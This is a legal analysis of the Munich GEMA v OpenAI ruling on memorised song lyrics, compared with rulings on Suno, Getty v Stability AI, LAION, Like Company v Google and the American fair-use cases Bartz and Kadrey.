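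Doing this for GEMA's whole repertoire would be harder, because OpenAI would need a reliable collection of the lyrics to search for. The orders do not require OpenAI to cover the whole repertoire.

Even with a new model that had never been trained on "Über den Wolken", ChatGPT could search the web, find the lyrics on a lyrics site and display them. It is unclear whether the injunction covers such output. Its wording is broad enough, but it refers to GEMA's test chats, in which ChatGPT did not search the web.

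### Withdrawing a model or moving it abroad

If OpenAI withdraws a model and removes it from its German servers, both kinds of infringement end for that model. Removing the model only from ChatGPT's menu would leave the copy on those servers.

Withdrawing a model does not end the legal dispute. German courts presume that someone who has infringed a right once may do so again, and normally only a binding promise like the one GEMA's warning letter asked for removes that presumption (221). OpenAI never gave one, so the court could still issue an order covering GPT-4 months after OpenAI had withdrawn it from ChatGPT in Germany.

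German copyright law would not apply to a model moved abroad, but the Suno case shows how a company can still end up with a copy in Germany. Suno trained its model in the United States and hosts its website there. But for users in Germany, an outside provider stores the model on German edge servers, which are close to users to speed up responses (paragraph 25 of the LG München I judgment on Suno). GEMA argued that Suno had accepted this even if it had not chosen the location.

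The Suno orders also make the move abroad less useful. The judges banned four things separately:

- copying the songs in the United States to train a model
- storing them in a model in Germany
- offering a model or application that contains them to the public in Germany
- infringing outputs

Moving the servers would help only with the ban on storage. When it sued OpenAI, GEMA did not ask for an order against offering the model, but it could do so in a new case.

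### Whether the ban is disproportionate

OpenAI argued that an injunction of uncertain reach would leave it unsure whether it had to close its service in Germany. It considered this disproportionate, because displaying lyrics is a tiny part of ChatGPT's use, while a closure would harm education, research and the economy. It added that the nine lyrics are already free to read online (112).

Patent law expressly lets a court refuse an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship. The Copyright Act contains such a rule for the destruction and recall of copies, but not for injunctions. The judges left open whether a general principle of proportionality could fill the gap, because they thought OpenAI's case failed even if it could (227). They gave several reasons in paragraph 228:

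- An injunction always causes hardship, and OpenAI had not shown any special hardship.
- The interests of third parties count only indirectly.
- Other companies offer the same technology, so users would still have access to models that do not infringe or that run under licences.
- OpenAI could buy a licence.
- An infringement by one website does not entitle anyone else to use the work.

The argument about other companies is the weakest, because the judges named no such model and competitors' models may have memorised the same songs. Cooper and colleagues found that models of similar size differ widely in how much they memorise, which gives the argument some support, but nobody tested rival chatbots on the nine lyrics for this case.

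OpenAI's argument that it would have to close its German service holds only if the order covers all its models and OpenAI can neither remove the lyrics from them nor replace them. If the order covers only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, withdrawing those two would be enough to comply.

OpenAI also asked for at least six months to adapt if it lost. The judges refused because OpenAI had known of the infringements since GEMA's formal warning of 6 November 2024 and could have trained a new model since then (229). This reasoning assumes that a new model would comply. OpenAI presented GPT-5 nine months after the warning, and the parties still disagreed about whether newer versions infringe. Six months might be enough to build a model, but nobody showed that it would be enough to build one without the lyrics.

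As a last resort, OpenAI wanted to pay compensation instead of stopping. Section 100 of the Copyright Act allows this only for infringers who acted without intent or negligence. The judges found OpenAI at least negligent because it had helped to confirm in 2021 that GPT-2 had memorised training data, in a study co-written by one of its employees. Several of the same researchers later extracted training data from GPT-3.5 Turbo and told OpenAI before publishing their results (232).

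### GEMA's licence and its price

Both injunctions forbid using the lyrics "without the consent" of GEMA, so with a licence OpenAI could leave its models unchanged. Past damages would need a separate settlement. So would ChatGPT's errors in reproducing the lyrics, because the lyricists have authorised GEMA to act against distortions of their texts (145).

GEMA's *Two components* sets out the terms of its 2024 licensing model for generative AI:

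- The provider of an AI service pays 30% of the net income that the model or system generates, including subscription fees.
- A minimum fee applies if the service earns little or nothing, and depends on how much output it produces.
- Rightholders also receive a share when people use the generated music later, for example on streaming platforms or as background music. This must be at least as much as they would receive for music made by humans.
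- The terms apply to every provider in the German market, wherever it trained its model.

A 30% share of income would be hard to defend for ChatGPT, though it is a conceivable starting point for negotiations with a music generator, whose entire product is music. If €20 of a ChatGPT subscription remained after deductions, GEMA would receive €6, even though the subscriber might never ask about a song. Publishers of books, newspapers and scientific journals could make similar demands, and four groups of rightholders each claiming 30% would together claim 120% of the income.

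OpenAI accused GEMA of suing to impose this licensing model. GEMA replied that the model applies to music, not to the lyrics in this case, and the judges noted that GEMA had not offered OpenAI any particular licensing model (224). There is therefore no public price for the licence OpenAI would need.

German law obliges collecting societies such as GEMA to license on reasonable terms. If the two sides disagree only about the price, the Collecting Societies Act lets a user hold the licence during the dispute by paying the amount it accepts and either paying the rest under reservation or depositing it. OpenAI could use this route to avoid an injunction without first accepting GEMA's price.

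A licence would not show whose work had contributed to which answer. Welp told ZEVEDI that nobody can measure this at present, but that GEMA already deals with similar problems. When a restaurant pays to play background music, for example, GEMA distributes the money according to estimates of what people generally play, rather than recording every song.

GEMA also sells a ready-made training dataset, PLAI, which combines recordings with the necessary rights. According to GEMA, it is meant for tools that help musicians with tasks such as analysis and transcription, not for services that generate new music. It would be of little use to OpenAI for lyrics.

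No licence between GEMA and OpenAI had become public by early December 2026. Welp said settlement talks with Suno had failed because the company insisted it did not need a licence. VG WORT, the German collecting society for authors and publishers of texts, knew of only isolated deals between individual rightholders and AI companies. Klos thinks OpenAI would probably have to accept a GEMA licence if the higher courts upheld the ruling.

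## How other courts have answered the same questions

The Regional Court ruled for GEMA in a second AI case, against the music generator Suno, on 31 July 2026. Courts in London, Hamburg and California have ruled on related questions, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule on its first generative AI case. Of these courts, only the Court of Justice would issue a judgment that binds the Higher Regional Court.

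### GEMA v Suno: the songs and the prompts

Suno turns a written request into a recording, usually with vocals. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), GEMA sued over six compositions, but not their recordings. The compositions are "Atemlos", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's case against OpenAI also involves "Atemlos", but concerns its lyrics rather than its music.

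According to the full judgment, LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers ran the tests by typing in each song's title, its complete original lyrics and a musical style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They specified no melody, harmony or rhythm (paragraph 26). GEMA recognised the original music in the results.

In the OpenAI case, prompts like these would have been worthless as evidence because they contained the words the model was supposed to produce. Against Suno, GEMA claimed only the music. Suno replied that the lyrics largely determine the music too, because the number of syllables and their stress dictate the rhythm and the shape of the melody (71). GEMA said that lyrics influence only the stress (34). Suno has a point about rhythm but is less convincing about melody, because composers have often set the same words to quite different tunes.

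GEMA entered 338 prompts in total, from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos" (27). Suno makes two recordings per prompt, and GEMA filed the ones that showed the infringement most clearly (35). This selection weakens the evidence more for songs with more prompts. If a tune written to fit the lyrics had a 1% chance of resembling the original by accident, the chance of at least one accidental resemblance would be about 8% among the 8 recordings for "Mambo No. 5" and 97% among the 352 for "Atemlos".

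The true chance of accidentally matching a long stretch of melody must be far below 1%, and GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing music. Unlike the OpenAI judgment, the Suno judgment does at least record the number of attempts.

### What the Suno ruling adds on memorisation

Suno raised objections similar to those of OpenAI and the first ruling's academic critics. It argued that a copy must be objectively and precisely identifiable in whatever context someone uses the medium (88). It said that no "parameter player" exists that could make a work in the parameters perceptible (89). It also said that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data, and asked why they would contain these six songs (67).

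A model has too little room to store most of its training data, but it could store the lyrics of six songs. GEMA picked international hits, which probably appeared in the training data many times.

The judges again held that the model contained copies. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), they compared it with JPEG and MP3 files and considered research on extracting training data. Pinsent Masons reports that the court disagreed with the opposing view that a model holds only scattered information, which it assembles when prompted. Conventus Law says the judgment builds on the chamber's reasoning about OpenAI. These accounts suggest that the judges extended their original test from text to music despite the criticism.

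The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that the text and data mining exception failed again because it does not cover memorisation. Suno had also taken the songs from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier to downloading (13), so the court found that it lacked lawful access, The Freelance reports. OpenAI does not obviously share this problem. Suno also argued that copyright law demanded nothing more of it than publishing the summary of training data that the EU AI Act requires (93). Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) lists the failure of that defence among the main lessons of the case.

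The judges held Suno, not the user, responsible for the outputs, even though GEMA had pasted in whole lyrics. That fits the idea that responsibility depends on who supplied the protected material, because GEMA was claiming the tune, which came from the model.

OpenAI could cite one part of the Suno ruling against the chamber's November 2025 finding that ChatGPT's answers make the lyrics available to the public. In July 2026, the same chamber rejected GEMA's claims against Suno under the right of making available (111) but upheld its fallback claims that Suno communicated the songs to the public in another way. OpenAI would probably gain little from this argument, because GEMA has a similar fallback claim in the appeal.

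The Suno ruling is weak support for GEMA in other respects. It comes from the same chamber, so it is not an independent second opinion. Its evidence also has a familiar gap, since the list at paragraph 108 mentions no court-appointed expert. The judges heard a witness and played all the songs in court (108), and PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that they carried out their own musical analysis.

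After the ruling, Suno intended to explore all its options, including an appeal, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*. It is not publicly clear whether Suno appealed. An appeal would also go to the Higher Regional Court, which could then have to consider memorisation in two kinds of model.

### Jurisdiction over training in the United States

The largest difference from the OpenAI case is that GEMA also challenged the copies Suno made to train its model. Suno made them in the United States, where American copyright law applies. A German court can apply foreign law, but it first needs jurisdiction over the dispute.

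The judges based their jurisdiction on section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act. Under the first part, a collecting society must sue where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. Under the second, a society that could sue the same infringer in several places may bring all its claims in one of them. Suno offers its service in Munich, so GEMA could sue there over infringements in Germany (116), and the judges let it add the claims about training in the United States (119).

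Suno objected that this rule cannot give a German court power over events that took place entirely abroad. The rule's history gives this objection some support. In explaining the original version in 1962, lawmakers used the example of an event organiser who travels from town to town and infringes copyright at each stop (126).

The judges answered that lawmakers had deliberately chosen abstract wording, which requires only that the infringer be the same. German courts generally infer their international jurisdiction from the rules on local jurisdiction, and the judges saw no reason to treat this rule differently (122). Only collecting societies can use it, and the law regulates them closely, so the judges did not think it would give German courts excessive reach (127). They added that international law confines a state to its own territory when it enforces judgments, but allows it to decide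 cases based on other connections (129).

The argument is coherent, but a travelling organiser is very different from an American training run, and an appeal court could well disagree. GEMA could also find it hard to enforce the order on training. A German court can fine Suno, but collecting the money in the United States would need American courts to cooperate.

Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the Suno decision the first European ruling to hold that training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability. The judges found the training itself unlawful under American law, though, and applied German law to the copies and outputs in Germany.

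None of this is part of the OpenAI appeal, because GEMA did not challenge OpenAI's training copies. But if other courts accept the reasoning, GEMA could bring a new case about those copies. Even if OpenAI won its appeal on memorisation, it could then still face a claim in Munich over training in America.

### Fair use and the American rulings on regurgitation

Suno defended its training as fair use. American courts weigh four factors when deciding fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. They are more likely to accept a use that is transformative, meaning that it gives the material a new purpose.

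Suno relied on two California rulings from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which both treated training on books as highly transformative (80). The Munich judges distinguished those cases because the training data in them were "not, or not substantially, made accessible to users in the outputs", according to the judgment as quoted by The Decoder. JUVE Patent reports that simple prompts had led Suno to produce music substantially similar to the originals.

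In *Bartz*, the authors suing Anthropic did not allege that its chatbot, Claude, had given users infringing copies of their books, and Anthropic had put software between the model and the user to prevent this. Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models retained compressed copies of the books, and still considered the training fair use. He remarked that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed.

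In *Kadrey*, the evidence showed that Meta's Llama models could produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. This result depended heavily on who was suing. Cooper and colleagues extracted much of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, so J. K. Rowling would have had very different evidence to support a claim.

The two American rulings are of little help to OpenAI in Munich, because German law has no equivalent of fair use and neither judge decided whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. A filter that keeps memorised text from users helped Anthropic to show fair use, but the Munich judges would still find a copy in the model behind the filter.

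In 2024, another Californian judge let a group of artists pursue their claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI* that an image model is itself an infringing copy of works it was trained on. He decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue. Lemley and Cooper, who count more than a hundred pending American lawsuits over generative AI, consider the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful in deciding whether a model is a copy.

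### Getty Images v Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the picture agency Getty Images. The two rulings look like opposites, and Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* presents them that way. The Freelance says that the Suno ruling also directly contradicts the British one.

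Most of Getty's original case never reached a decision. Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs. That left secondary infringement, which Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* describes as aimed at people who deal in infringing goods further down the supply chain, such as an importer of pirated DVDs.

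British law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stability's model met this description because creating its weights in the UK would have been an infringement. This argument did not depend on the finished weights containing any photographs.

The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Getty's claim that Stability AI's model was an infringing copy. She was prepared to treat something intangible, such as the model's weights, as an article, but the claim failed because the weights held no copy of the works. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes her holding that a model which does not store or reproduce copyright works, and never has, is not an infringing copy of them.

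Smith's ruling therefore conflicts less with the Munich ruling than it appears to. She did not need to decide whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy, because she proceeded on the basis that the model before her stored none. The Munich judges found that GPT-4 did store copies. They would also have dismissed the claim about the models if they had found that GPT-4 retained only general patterns.

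The statutes differ as well:

| | Getty's remaining copyright claim | GEMA's claim about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Importing or dealing in an infringing copy | Making a copy |
| Must the defendant have known or had reason to know? | Yes | Not for an injunction |
| Did the claimant allege that the works were in the model? | No | Yes |
| Do new Court of Justice rulings bind the court? | No, since Brexit | Yes |

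OpenAI can cite *Getty* to argue that a model can learn from works without containing them. To use *Getty* against GEMA, OpenAI would first have to overturn the finding that its models contain the nine lyrics.

The part of *Getty* on outputs is less well known and helps GEMA more. Stable Diffusion had generated some pictures with Getty's watermark, and Smith found that a few of them infringed Getty's trade marks. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that she held Stability responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because Stability had ultimate control over the training data. The Munich judges gave a similar reason for holding OpenAI responsible for the lyrics. But Smith was applying trade mark law, which has its own rules on who counts as using a mark.

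In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to challenge her reading of "infringing copy". Her decision, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, calls the issue a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ and which no court had considered for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, so it had to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the case as pending on appeal.

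If Getty wins, British law could be stricter than the Munich ruling. A model might then be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, even if nobody could extract a photograph from it.

### Kneschke v LAION

The Hamburg case concerns only the collection of data. LAION, a German non-profit, published a set of nearly six billion image links with descriptions, which developers used to train image generators. To check that the descriptions matched, LAION downloaded the images and ran them through software. One image was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION downloaded from the website of a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated programs.

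The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. It also suggested, though it did not have to decide the point, that a reservation in ordinary language might count as machine-readable.

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It upheld the research exception and held that the general text and data mining exception covered the download too. The agency's reservation did not rule out the general exception, because it was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

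The Hamburg courts did not rule on copies in a trained model, so their rulings don't contradict the Munich judges, who also thought that the exception can cover preparing training data. The Hamburg appeal ruling would matter if the Munich appeal judges read the exception more broadly and had to decide whether GEMA had validly opted out.

Under the Hamburg approach, whether a notice is machine-readable depends on the state of technology at the time of copying. That favours OpenAI for GPT-4, because it must have collected the training data before releasing the model in March 2023. The argument may be weaker for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, depending on when OpenAI collected its training data.

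The Munich appeal judges do not have to follow the Hamburg court, since the two courts have the same rank. But if they disagreed with it, they would have a strong reason to allow a further appeal.

### Like Company v Google

Like Company runs Hungarian news websites funded by advertising. It says Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. Rijo describes the company's one example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked the chatbot to summarise the article, the answer described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the original.

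The company relies on a separate right for press publishers, which covers online uses of their publications under Article 15 of the 2019 directive. It does not claim copyright in its articles. This makes the case poorly suited to answering questions about AI in general. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, May 2026) urges the Court of Justice to be cautious and calls the reference problematic. Its co-author Alexander Peukert also criticised the Munich ruling.

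The Hungarian court sent its questions in April 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). The Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges for important cases, heard the parties on 10 March 2026, as Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU* (2026) reports. Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November. The table shows his advice and how each question relates to the Munich appeal.

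| Question | Szpunar's advice | Relevance to OpenAI's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot make an article available by showing text partly identical to it? | As a rule yes, if its wording is systematically recognisable in answers | The claim about making lyrics available |
| Is training a reproduction? | Inadmissible, but training involves acts of reproduction | Whether the models are copies |
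| Does the text and data mining exception cover training? | Inadmissible, but as a rule yes | Whether OpenAI needed a licence for the copies in its models |
| Is an answer a reproduction by the chatbot's provider? | It can be, depending on its wording and how the chatbot obtained the article | Who answers for ChatGPT's outputs |

The Advocate General considers the two questions about training hypothetical, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He reasons that nothing shows Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication anyway. But in the Munich case, both sides agree that OpenAI trained on the nine lyrics, so the same questions would not be hypothetical there.

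Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" in a separate part of his opinion, under a heading that says training involves acts of reproduction. The press release reports no conclusion on memorised texts. He warns that his views on the hypothetical questions are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases, so neither side in Munich should rely too heavily on them.

Szpunar's account of the exception is more useful. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he sets two limits on it. First, developers must have lawful access, so they can't use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. A fan page with the lyrics of "Bochum" would probably not count as obviously illegal, even if the fan never asked permission. Second, developers must respect valid opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs in robots.txt, and those in a website's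 terms of use if current crawlers can reliably process them. The Hamburg appeal judges took a similar approach.

Szpunar's view offers less support for OpenAI's argument that people who put lyrics online consent to their use. Google made a similar argument about freely accessible articles, and Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected it for chatbot answers.

His test of whether readers still need the original could help OpenAI with the shortest passages. A complete chorus might replace the original for some users, but four lines of "Männer" would hardly replace the song. GEMA would answer that the press right protects publishers' investment, whereas authors' copyright covers even short creative passages under *Infopaq*.

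### What a judgment would bind the Munich court to

The judges of the Court of Justice began deliberating in November 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Cornelißen writes that the judges often follow the Advocate General. Their interpretation will bind the Hungarian court and, as the press release states, other national courts that face a similar problem.

If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar and declines to answer the questions about training, the Higher Regional Court will have no binding guidance on whether a model can be a copy or whether the exception covers such a copy. It will have to decide both points itself or refer its own questions.

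A full answer from the Court of Justice could decide much of the appeal. If the court held that the text and data mining exception covers every copy that training leaves in a model, the Munich order on models could stand only if GEMA had validly opted out or OpenAI had lacked lawful access. If the court instead held that a model's parameters can never be a reproduction, the order would fail and OpenAI would not need the exception.

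The answers on outputs would apply only partly to lyrics. Press publishers and authors have the same reproduction right, in Article 2 of the 2001 directive, so the Munich judges would have to take any general explanation of it into account. But authors also have a broader right to control communication to the public, which Article 15 does not give press publishers. GEMA's fallback claim relies on that broader right, and a judgment in the Hungarian case may not address it.

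### The courts compared

| Case | Is the model a copy? | Does an exception apply? | Who answers for outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 (under appeal) | Yes, of nine lyrics | Not to copies in the model | OpenAI, if the prompt is simple |
| *GEMA v Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | Yes, of six compositions | No, and American fair use does not cover the training | Suno |
| *Getty v Stability AI*, London, November 2025 (appeal pending) | No, because it stores no works | Not decided | Stability AI, under trade mark law only |
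| *Kneschke v LAION*, Hamburg, September 2024 and December 2025 | Not at issue | Yes, to the collection of data | Not at issue |
| *Like Company v Google*, Advocate General's opinion, November 2026 (not binding) | Considered hypothetical | Yes, to training as a rule | The provider, if the use is inherent in its business or its safeguards are inadequate |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | Assumed for the sake of argument | Yes, fair use for training | Not at issue, as the authors alleged no infringing outputs |
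| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California, June 2025 | Not decided | Yes, fair use on the evidence in that case | Not decided, as the models could produce only short fragments |
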